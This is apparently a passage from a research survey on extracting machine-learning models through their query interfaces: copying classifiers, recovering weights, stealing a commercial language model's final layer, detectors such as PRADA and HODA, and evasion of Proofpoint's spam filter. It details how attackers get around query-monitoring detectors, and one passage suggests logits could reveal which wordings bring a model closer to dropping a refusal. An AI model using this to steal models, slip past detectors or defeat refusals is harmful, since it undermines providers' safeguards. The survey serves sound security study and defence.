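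The target's labels for these images show how far the attacker must alter an image in a given direction before the label changes, which is close to the information needed for a targeted attack. Such queries probably bring the copy's gradient closer to the target's, in the terms used by Demontis and colleagues, although Juuti and colleagues did not measure this. But the altered images look less like real photographs, so the copy learns less from them about ordinary photographs.

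The steps towards random classes had a size of 64/255 and the colour changes about 25/255, so the table doesn't compare them on equal terms. On signs, larger steps increased transfer and reduced agreement. The paper also compares the methods at the same step size, with an attacker who sees only labels. In that test, steps towards random classes gave 50.8% agreement and 76.3% targeted transfer, while colour changes gave 63.9% agreement and 9.5% targeted transfer. The difference in step size therefore doesn't explain why one method gives higher agreement and the other higher transfer.

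The result may not carry over to other tasks, since on digits colour changes (here, changes of brightness) were worse for both purposes. The choice between the methods also matters mainly to an attacker who wants the model to mistake a stop sign for one particular other sign. When any wrong sign counted as a success, the colour copy still fooled the target 98.4% of the time in the like-for-like test, against 100% for the other method.

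### What scores and architecture are worth to each attacker

Juuti and colleagues tested how much an attacker who uses only real images loses when the provider returns labels without scores. Full scores improved the copy's agreement with the provider's model by 0 to 3 percentage points. With 50 images per class, scores raised targeted transfer from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on signs. They raised non-targeted transfer from 48% to 65% on digits but by at most 4 points on signs, where it was already above 90%.

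Scores probably improved transfer more than agreement because they show how far an image is from changing class, which helps the copy match the target's gradients.

Juuti and colleagues conclude that hiding or distorting scores is ineffective because extraction works without them. That is reasonable for theft on their two tasks. Their results suggest, however, that hiding scores somewhat hinders targeted deception, although an attacker can make up for it with more queries. With labels alone, about 110,000 queries gave 76.3% targeted transfer, more than twice the rate with full scores and 2,150 real photographs.

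On other tasks, hiding the scores protects better against theft. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, copied classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In one attack, Knockoff Nets, the attacker queries the target with photographs from a different public collection. After 50,000 queries, withholding the scores reduced the copy's agreement with the target from 80.2% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 34.6% on CIFAR-100. Many of the photographs show things the target has no class for. A single label for such a photograph carries little information, whereas 100 scores show how strongly it resembles each class.

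The evidence on steps towards random classes is less consistent. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that scores added 9 to 11 points of agreement for this attack. Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, repeated the attack on four image tasks and found that scores added 1.2 to 4.5 points of accuracy. Juuti's 0 to 3 points should therefore not be taken as a general rule. A provider that withholds scores can expect little protection against a thief who has plenty of images of the right kind, and more against one who has to use unrelated photographs.

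The architecture of the copy also affects the two attackers differently. Juuti and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one to five layers and copied each of them with all five architectures. Copies at least as complex as the target almost always agreed with it well enough, while simpler copies did much worse. Non-targeted adversarial examples transferred less often from 19 of the 20 copies with a different architecture from the target than from the copy with the same architecture. The loss was less than 1% of the matching copy's transfer rate in two cases, but 47% for a four-layer copy of a one-layer target.

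A thief who doesn't know the target's architecture can therefore choose a large network and expect a good copy, but an attacker who wants to fool the target has more reason to learn its architecture. So keeping the architecture secret protects slightly better against deception than against theft, at least for small digit classifiers.

Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates usually worked better, but Juuti's one-layer copies lost between 68% and 85% of the transfer rate when the target had more layers. These results seem to conflict, but Demontis and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas Juuti's simplest copies could not reproduce the more complex targets.

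### Detecting extraction from the spacing of queries

Juuti and colleagues also proposed a detector, PRADA, which examines how a customer's queries relate to each other. A single synthetic image may look harmless, but a method that produces thousands of them leaves a regular pattern. For example, unless clipping limits the change, a fast gradient sign step of 0.1 changes each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image by 0.1, which puts the new image at a distance of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from the original. Thousands of such steps produce this same distance repeatedly.

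Distances between random points in a box roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected ordinary customers' queries to behave similarly. PRADA works as follows:

1. For each new query, find the class that the target assigns to it.
2. Measure the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer in that class, and add it to a list D.
3. To save memory, keep the new query for later comparisons only if this distance exceeds a threshold for the class. The threshold is the mean of the distances for the stored queries minus their standard deviation, and it never falls.
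4. Once D has more than 100 entries, remove those that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
5. Test whether the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, and raise an alarm if they deviate too much.

The last step uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ·x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ depend on where sorted values from a normal distribution are expected to fall. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution and lower when they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ, so a higher δ catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

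| Target and threshold | False alarms | Papernot's method | Steps towards random classes | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 120 queries | 130 queries | Not tested |
| Signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 430 queries | Missed | 550 queries |
| Signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 queries | Missed | 480 queries |
| Signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences | 430 queries | 440 queries | 440 queries |

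PRADA usually detected the attack soon after the attacker ran out of real images and began sending synthetic ones. By then the attacker had a copy trained only on the real images. For digits, this copy had 82.9% agreement but only 6.5% targeted transfer, so blocking the attacker at that point did more to prevent targeted deception than to prevent theft.

At δ = 0.87, PRADA missed the attack with 84.8% targeted transfer because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances between queries that resembled those between ordinary photographs of signs. A provider that set the threshold to avoid all false alarms would therefore have detected the attack that produced the more accurate copy, but missed the one whose copy was more useful for fooling the original model.

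Raising δ to 0.94 exposed that attack but also flagged some legitimate use. A car approaching a sign, for example, may send a series of nearly identical photographs. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs each, which caused many false alarms at the higher threshold. They concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. They counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, so even a low rate can matter. At 0.6%, a provider would see about 0.7 false alarms for every 6,000 legitimate queries.

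An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries whose distances fill the gaps in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues calculated that this takes roughly three to ten extra queries for each useful one. On digits, Papernot's method with 1,600 queries would need another 14,274. These figures are lower bounds, because they chose suitable distances without making images to match. When they tried to make such images by adding noise to real ones or by using noise alone, PRADA still detected the attack or the search took too long.

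### Photographs as queries, and the detectors that followed

PRADA looks for regular spacing among queries, so it has little to detect when a thief sends unrelated photographs. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested PRADA on the CIFAR-10 classifier with 500 queries per attacker. It caught 96.7% and 94.2% of the attackers who used the two gradient-based methods, but only 4.4% and 1.6% of those who used ready-made photographs. On CIFAR-100 it caught none of the photograph attacks, even after 1,000 queries.

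Attacks using photographs also produced much better copies. With full scores, the two photograph attacks on CIFAR-10 reached about 80% agreement, compared with 41% and 44% for the gradient-based attacks. PRADA was therefore good at detecting attacks that borrowed a technique from adversarial examples, but could barely detect those that worked without it.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues propose a detector, HODA, that measures how hard each query is for the target model. The provider saves several versions of the model during training, for instance after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 passes through the data. An image is easy if all the saved versions give it the same label, and hard if it gets its final label only in the last version. Ordinary customers send many easy images. Synthetic images and photographs of other subjects tend to be hard because they differ from the target's training data.

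HODA counts how many of a customer's queries fall into each level of difficulty and compares this histogram with a normal one, using 1 minus their correlation as the distance. With 11 saved versions, HODA detected all four kinds of attack on both classifiers after 100 queries, with false alarms for 0.02% of simulated ordinary customers. It needs no example of an attack to set its threshold, but the provider must run every query through all the saved versions.

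HODA's low false-alarm rate depends on which images ordinary customers send. The simulated customers sent images from the test sets that accompany the target's training data. Real customers may send blurred photographs or unusual objects, which HODA could also rate as hard. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested images from another collection that shares classes with CIFAR-10 and describe the performance as decent.

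HODA was also tested against attackers who hide their queries among ordinary ones. These attackers had 1,000 ordinary images, which they repeated as often as necessary. If 90% of the queries are ordinary, an attack needs ten times as many queries in total. HODA still detected most of these attacks when it observed more queries per customer. The exception was the photograph attacks on CIFAR-10 with 90% ordinary queries, which it did not reliably detect within 4,000 queries.

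Later detectors follow the same general idea of comparing queries with the target's normal inputs. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a query's features inside the target network lie from those of typical training images. On traffic signs, it needed 50 queries to raise an alarm, with an average confidence of 96.08%. *SAME* (2023) instead detects attacks by reconstructing the queries and needs no additional dataset.

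Some studies report near-perfect detection, but the detector of Chakraborty and colleagues was between 72.5% and 95.9% accurate across twelve combinations of task and attack. It combines the target's uncertainty about a query with the customer's behaviour over time, and it was better than the two detectors they compared it with in every case.

Image generators have since made the thief's queries harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. *DiMEx* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to create queries for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each query looks natural enough to pass PRADA. A detector that tracks how the queries change over time reduced the attack's success rate to 21.6%, which the paper describes as about three times better than PRADA.

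*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) similarly concludes that methods that analyse query patterns do well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary customers. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the field needs guidelines for testing defences, like those for adversarial examples, where researchers are expected to test against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. They also found that none of the 47 papers attacked newer kinds of image classifier, such as vision transformers, so it is uncertain how far any of these results apply to these newer classifiers.

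*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model* (2026) describes a detector that compares a window of a language model's traffic with ordinary traffic. In one test, the attacker was copying a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of the traffic, the detector caught 84% of cases. Adaptive attackers, who chose less conspicuous queries, reduced this to 70%, but their copy's agreement with the target also fell, from 78.3% to 70.1%. At 10% of traffic or more, the detector caught every case.

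That loss of eight points would make the copy less useful to a thief, but not necessarily worse for deception, since agreement and transfer diverged so far on traffic signs.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests defences against six ways of copying a language model using only the text it produces. It also covers attackers who paraphrase the answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. Such rewriting may remove hidden marks that would identify the copy's origin, but it may also remove information the copy needs. The benchmark therefore measures the copy's abilities, its similarity to the target, and whether the provider can trace it.

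### Attackers who query the target but don't copy it

Some attackers estimate the target's gradient from its answers instead of using a surrogate. Juuti and colleagues calculated that one such method needs several thousand queries per adversarial example on digits and several hundred on traffic signs. They suggested that a detector that stores earlier queries could stop it.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for these attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who wants to estimate a gradient must probe many points close to the same image, so the queries are nearly identical. The detector stores each customer's recent queries and calculates the average distance from a new query to its k nearest neighbours. If this average is too small, the provider cancels the account. PRADA instead checks the shape of the whole distribution of distances and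 can raise an alarm even if no two queries are especially close.

A detector that compared images pixel by pixel would be easy to fool, because a slight rotation changes many pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a network to convert each image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike have similar lists. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if a customer sent them in random order. They also tested attackers who disguise each query, for instance with small transformations, and infer the answer they wanted from the result. They report that the detector remained effective.

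The test with randomly ordered images does not cover customers who submit images from a camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that legitimate queries can also be unexpectedly similar, which causes false alarms in detectors that compare one query at a time. It adds that newer attacks adjust the direction and size of their steps to stay just outside the threshold. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that one adaptive attack got past its detector only by adding so much noise that the images no longer worked as adversarial examples.

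A record of earlier queries can help against both threats. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes detectors for deception and for theft that have the same four parts: a classifier, a way to extract features from queries, a store of earlier queries, and a similarity threshold. One such detector, SEAT, can force a thief to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. But this shared approach works only against thieves who send many similar queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues note that SEAT is ineffective against those who send unrelated photographs.

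### What a customer's history cannot show

PRADA and HODA judge each account separately. HODA assumes that every user has one account tied to an email address or phone number, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA. Because PRADA needs more than 100 distances before it tests anything, an attacker who sends at most 100 queries from each account never triggers it. Copying the traffic-sign classifier with about 110,000 queries would then take roughly 1,100 accounts, and the operators of some copying campaigns against language models have used thousands.

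Because of this weakness, Chen and colleagues measure success by how many accounts the attacker must open to produce one adversarial example, since each account may require a credit card, a phone number or a fee. *Blacklight* (2020) argues that Chen and colleagues' detector is still vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts, because it clears its record after each alarm and catches only a small share of an attack's queries.

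Comparing accounts with one another may help. Yao and colleagues found that queries produced by the same extraction method deviate from normal traffic in similar ways, and used this to identify cooperating accounts with more than 91% accuracy. The problem is smaller for a model that runs on a customer's own device behind hardware protection. The device has only one user, so Juuti and colleagues expect that blocking the attacker would work.

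Comparing accounts cannot reveal an attack prepared on a finished copy, so the provider has to detect the extraction as it happens. If the attacker uses a public model as the surrogate, there is no extraction to detect, and the attacker's first query may be the finished adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues state that their detector "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", so they combine it with *ensemble adversarial training*, in which the provider trains the target on adversarial examples built on other models. This makes the target harder to fool with examples from a surrogate. Chen and colleagues note that it is not effective against attackers who query the target to build their examples, so the detector is needed against them.

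## Recovering a model's weights from its answers

An attacker with a functionally equivalent copy effectively has white-box access to the target, so every adversarial example that fools the copy also fools the target. Some researchers have tried to build such copies by calculating the target's parameters from its answers. They have succeeded with simple models and small networks, but have recovered only a single layer of commercial language models.

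### A spammer can manage without the weights

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who can test any message against a filter but learns only whether the filter blocks it. The spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal message that would sell the product best. Any change to the ideal message makes it less useful to the spammer, who therefore wants to get it past the filter with as little loss as possible.

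If the filter is linear and its features can take any value, the spammer can find the weights. They start from the blocked message and change one feature at a time to its value in the other message. When the label flips, the last feature they changed has a nonzero weight. The spammer can't learn the scale of the weights from labels, so they can set the size of this weight to 1 and use the feature to place a message exactly one unit from the boundary. They then find how far each of the other features must move to flip the label. A feature that must move by 4, for example, has a weight of size 1/4. The spammer then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

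Many spam filters only record whether each word is present, so the spammer can't change a feature gradually. For such filters, Lowd and Meek prove that finding out whether a given word ever affects the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The spammer can still evade the filter without recovering all its weights. If every change is equally undesirable, they can start with a message that passes and repeatedly undo one of its differences from the ideal message, or replace two differences with one, as long as the result still passes. The final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass.

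### Turning scores into equations

Recovering weights is much easier when the provider returns scores. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) start with a logistic regression for two classes. For an input x with d features, it returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w holds the weights and β is a constant. The attacker can reverse this formula:

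w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

A returned probability of 0.88, for example, means that w·x + β is about 2. The attacker chose x and knows p, so each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant β. With d + 1 answers, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns, as long as no equation follows from the others. The two-feature filter was the case d = 2, which took three queries.

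The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data the provider used for training. On several datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every test input. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than 10 cents.

With c classes, there are c·(d + 1) unknowns and the equations are no longer linear, but the attacker can solve them with the methods normally used to train such models. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against Amazon's service. They also attacked BigML, which let customers charge others for using their models.

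| Service and data | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, census records | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, credit applications | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, survey on steak | Decision tree | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their targets on every tested input. The digits data had 64 features and ten classes, so the model had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. Amazon charged 7 cents for the queries to the digits model and 15 cents for those to the census model. The census model took more queries because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into bins before using them. The researchers found the edges of the bins by varying each number until the score jumped.

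A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input instead of a formula that an attacker could reverse. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which stores the label and confidence score that the model returns. The credit tree had 26 leaves. The score often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use it to recognise the leaf. The attacker reconstructs the tests by changing one feature at a time and noting when the leaf changes.

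As in the attacks by Papernot and colleagues, the researchers had trained the targets in their own accounts. They also knew the type of model from the services' documentation. The result is still strong evidence that high-precision scores make simple models easy to steal.

Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places, as BigML already did, had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened them, but they still did much better than attacks that used only labels. Withholding scores raised the number of queries needed for two-class models about 50-fold, to 2,050 on average. For a neural network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), the attacker is not guaranteed to find the right solution. But with scores, 11,125 queries were enough to copy a network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

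Tramèr and colleagues list evasion of spam and malware filters as a motive for extraction, but they used an extracted copy to attack privacy, reconstructing the faces of 40 people from a model trained on their photographs. Extracting the model took about 41,000 queries, while an earlier method that queried the target directly would have needed about 800,000. Their attack needed fewer queries because it used one copy for all 40 faces. An attacker who wants many adversarial examples could reduce queries in the same way.

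### What a billion photographs added to a copy

To copy a large network, an attacker usually trains a new one on the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from this when the target learned from data that nobody else has. Their target had 193 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion Instagram photographs. The attacker used ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, but replaced the labels with the target's answers. The table compares the top-5 accuracy of these copies with that of networks trained on the public labels. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class is among the model's five most likely.

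| Photographs used | Attacker's network | Trained on public labels | Trained on the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 layers | 81.86% | 82.71% |
| 10% | 200 layers | 83.50% | 84.81% |
| All | 50 layers | 92.45% | 93.00% |
| All | 200 layers | 93.70% | 94.26% |

The target's answers were more useful than the public labels in every row, but the gains were small. (The paper's text gives the first two gains as 1.0 and 1.9 points, which doesn't match its table.) The best copy used about 1.3 million queries, gained 0.56 points, and was still almost 3 points below the target's 97.2%. Most of its accuracy came from having suitable photographs and labels for them, whether public or from the target. A thief without public labels would gain far more from the target's answers, since they would be the only labels available.

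Unlabelled images can also replace most queries. Jagielski and colleagues used *semi-supervised* training, in which the copy learns from a few labelled images and from its own predictions about many others. On photographs of house numbers, 250 queries produced a copy with 95.82% accuracy, compared with 97.36% for the target. Ordinary training needed more than 4,000 queries to reach the same accuracy as the copy.

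### Why copies of the same model disagree

Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, and graphics processors add small random differences in arithmetic. To measure the effect of this randomness, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly copied a classifier of clothing images using the same labelled data and compared the copies' answers on three kinds of input.

| Inputs | Same random seeds | Different random seeds |
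|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

So even a thief with the provider's exact training data and settings would get a copy that gives a different answer from the target on about one test image in 15. On adversarial examples built on the target, the two differ on about one in three.

A non-targeted attack can succeed even when the target and the copy disagree, so the disagreement doesn't mean that a third of attacks would fail. If the target mistakes an altered shirt for a coat and the copy mistakes it for a dress, the attack has fooled both. The disagreement matters more to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. This may help explain why copies in the earlier experiments were much better at causing any mistake than at causing a chosen one.

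### Reading weights from the bends in the output

To get closer to an exact copy, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights of networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer computes a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is off when the sum is negative and passes the sum on when it is positive. The network's output changes linearly with the input until a neuron switches on or off. The slope changes at that point, and an attacker can calculate the neuron's weights from the change.

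Take a network with a single hidden neuron:

output = 5 + 2·ReLU(3·x1 − 6·x2 − 3)

If an attacker keeps x2 at 0 and raises x1, the output stays at 5 until x1 reaches 1 and then rises by 6 per unit. The bend is at (1, 0). There the slope in the x1 direction changes by 6. In the x2 direction it changes by 12, so the second weight is twice as large as the first. To compare their signs, the attacker moves both features together. The slope then changes by 6, the difference between 12 and 6, so the weights have opposite signs. (With equal signs, it would have changed by 18.) The neuron must be exactly zero at the bend, which fixes its constant. The attacker's copy is

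output = 5 + 6·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 − 1)

The weights are different, but the two formulas give the same output for every input.

In a network with many hidden neurons, the attack has four steps:

1. Move along a random line through the input space, on which each neuron switches exactly once. Measure the output's slope at both ends of an interval and calculate where the two straight lines would meet. If the target's output at that point matches the calculation, the interval contains a single bend. Otherwise, divide it and try again.
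2. At each bend, measure how much the slope changes in the direction of every input feature. Each change is the product of the neuron's weight for that feature and its weight in the output layer. Dividing by the change for the first feature removes the output weight and leaves the ratios between the neuron's weights. Moving two features together gives their relative signs.
3. Determine on which side of the bend the neuron is on. In the example this was obvious, but in a larger network other neurons also affect the slope. The attacker therefore calculates an input at which every neuron's sum is zero, and moves it in a direction that affects only one neuron. The output changes only if that neuron switches on.
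4. With the hidden layer known, the output layer is a set of linear equations, which the attacker solves from answers already collected.

For digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. The smallest of these networks took about 150,000 queries. In larger networks, an occasional wrong weight also made the neuron's constant wrong, so the researchers corrected the constants and relearned the output layer by ordinary training. This gave 99.31% agreement at 400,000 parameters, using about 4.8 million queries.

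Adversarial examples built on these copies fooled the target every time, for all four network sizes tested. On images of digits, the researchers changed each pixel by at most 0.1. Examples built on the trained copies of MetaMind's classifier fooled it at most 84% of the time with changes of 0.3, although that test used a different target and a simpler attack. A near-exact copy therefore lets the attacker fool the target reliably with smaller changes.

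The method works only if the network has one hidden layer with fewer neurons than the input has features, and the provider returns logits as 64-bit numbers. Jagielski and colleagues report that the attack fails if the provider alters the scores, leaves some out or returns only labels. None of these measures would have stopped the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which used only labels.

### Networks that nobody can copy exactly

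Jagielski and colleagues also show that no method can efficiently produce an exact copy of every network. They construct networks that return zero except when k chosen features all fall within narrow ranges. If each feature has p possible values, the non-zero region could be in any of p^k places, and a query that returns zero rules out only one. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 4, an attacker might need about 4.3 billion queries for a network only 12 neurons wide.

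Checking a copy can be just as hard. The researchers prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. It compares a network that always returns zero with one that returns something else only for an input that picks out numbers with the right total, so deciding whether the two are equivalent would solve the problem.

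A third theorem, taken from earlier work, shows that the number of examples needed to learn a network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth for a broad class of learning methods, including ordinary training.

These theorems describe worst cases, and none of them protects a provider from deception. In the first example, a copy that always returns zero would disagree with the target on about one input in 4.3 billion. It isn't equivalent to the target, but few attackers would notice the difference. The assumptions behind the attack on one-layer networks exclude the hard cases.

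### Deeper networks, and labels alone

With more than one hidden layer, the attacker can't immediately tell which layer caused a bend. They also can't set the inputs of later neurons directly, and small errors in their estimate of the first layer grow in the next. Cryptographers have taken up the problem because a neural network, like a cipher, alternates linear and non-linear steps that involve secret numbers.

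*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) traces this work back to a 2020 attack that used logits. The running time of a 2024 version grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and in 2026 researchers carried out the complete attack on trained networks.

Other attacks need only labels, not logits, because labels are enough to locate the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. By measuring the boundary's direction on both sides of many bends, the attacker can work out each neuron's weights, but not which side of the bend has the neuron on. The first label-only attack, in 2024, took exponential time to find the correct side. A 2025 attack found it in polynomial time by walking along the boundary, starting at 100 to 1,000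 bends, but its developers tested this step on trained networks only with access to the target's internals.

Without further queries, Ito and colleagues identify the side of the bends where a neuron is on. A neuron affects the boundary's direction only when it is on, so the angle between the boundary and the neuron's weights varies more from bend to bend on that side. About 50 bends per neuron were usually enough. With this step, they extracted networks trained on images of digits and clothing, with 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but agreement on real or slightly altered images could differ.

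The attacker in this experiment knew the architecture and could send any numbers as input, and the target calculated with high precision. Two other papers from 2026 address attackers who don't know the architecture: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, which covers convolutional networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests of label-only attacks on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

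Researchers also dispute whether label-only extraction always takes polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points to neurons that are almost always on. The attacker needs to see a neuron switch on or off to recover its weights, and for these neurons that becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it leaves a noticeable error in the copy.

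Hiding scores therefore no longer guarantees that the weights stay secret, at least for small networks.

### One layer of a commercial language model

None of these methods works on a large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The input consists of tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. The models mostly use activation functions other than ReLU and contain components that the attacks can't handle. They are also far larger, and their interfaces return numbers of limited precision.

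Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output. A language model first turns a prompt p into a list of h internal numbers, g(p). The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W·g(p)

The number h is the model's *width*, and it is much smaller than l. In the open model LLaMA 7B, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. Whatever the prompt, every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of W, which lets the attacker find the width.

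Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). If the first two logits for some prompt are 2 and 5, the answer must be twice the first column plus five times the second, so the other two logits must be 9 and 17. An attacker who doesn't know W can find the width by collecting answers until each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. Here that happens after two independent answers, so the width is 2.

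Real answers contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead puts more than h answers into a large table and applies *singular value decomposition*, a calculation that splits the table into independent directions and measures the size of each. In descending order, the first h sizes are large and the rest are tiny. In tests on six open models, the position of the largest drop between consecutive sizes gave the width to within 1 for five of them. The exception was a version of GPT-2 with a nominal width of 768 that effectively used only 757 dimensions.

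The same calculation gives the weights, but only as W·G for some unknown h × h matrix G. As with the scaling of a neuron's weights, all the answers would stay the same if the rest of the model made the opposite change to its internal numbers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows G to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the internal numbers but not stretch them. The refinement relies on the model's final normalisation step, which places those numbers on a sphere.

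OpenAI's interface didn't return all the logits. It returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a *logit bias* to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token R that was most likely before. If y is a returned log-probability, then for each lifted token i

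zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The model subtracts the same amount from every logit to get log-probabilities, so that amount cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. Each query reveals four logits relative to z_R, the logit of a reference token, and the attacker repeats this for the other tokens. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
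|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, checked it against the real weights, and then deleted the data.

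After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several ways to do this. A provider can refuse queries that use both a logit bias and log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing log-probabilities alone isn't enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it and calculate the logit from the bias required. The best method without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, against 0.25 when they are available. Removing the logit bias stops all these attacks, but some customers have legitimate uses for it. A provider could also add false dimensions filled with random noise, so that the model appears wider than it is.

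### Did the stolen layer help anyone fool the model?

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and they leave attacks that build on it to future work. OpenAI had cited both safety and competition as reasons for keeping its models' details secret, but Carlini and colleagues' experiments don't show that revealing this layer made the models easier to fool.

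Stealing the final layer probably does little to help an attacker fool the model. The gradient the attacker needs is the layer's weight matrix, W, multiplied by the rate at which g(p), the vector fed into that layer, changes with the model's input. The theft reveals nothing about how the model computes g(p). In LLaMA 7B, the final layer holds about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2% of the model. An attacker can use the stolen layer to convert logits back into g(p), up to the unknown matrix G, but the result contains no information that the logits didn't already contain.

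The logits themselves may be more useful. Even without the final layer, an attacker who tries many wordings of a forbidden request could use the logits to see which wordings bring the model closer to complying while it still refuses. The restrictions that OpenAI and Google introduced to protect their weights might also hinder some attempts to fool their models, by making the logits harder to obtain.

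## Security filters copied in order to evade them: Proofpoint and Chrome

A spam filter is worth buying only if spammers can't get past it. Few attackers would want a copy to use as a filter, but they can use one to practise evading the original. In 2019, two researchers copied the security company Proofpoint's email filter and used the copy to get malicious messages past the original. Three years earlier, another group had reverse-engineered the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser.

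### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, Proofpoint's email filter scored each word in a message on several variables and labelled the message as spam if the overall score was too low. The filter wrote its scores in the email's header, which contains technical information that mail programs usually hide from the reader.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented their attack at DerbyCon, a security conference. Their code used datasets of emails with Proofpoint's scores to create a copy of the model (Pearce and Landers, 2019, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*). They then studied the copy to learn what gave an email a better score. According to an entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the live filter did not detect malicious emails written with this knowledge (entry reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint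 Evasion*).

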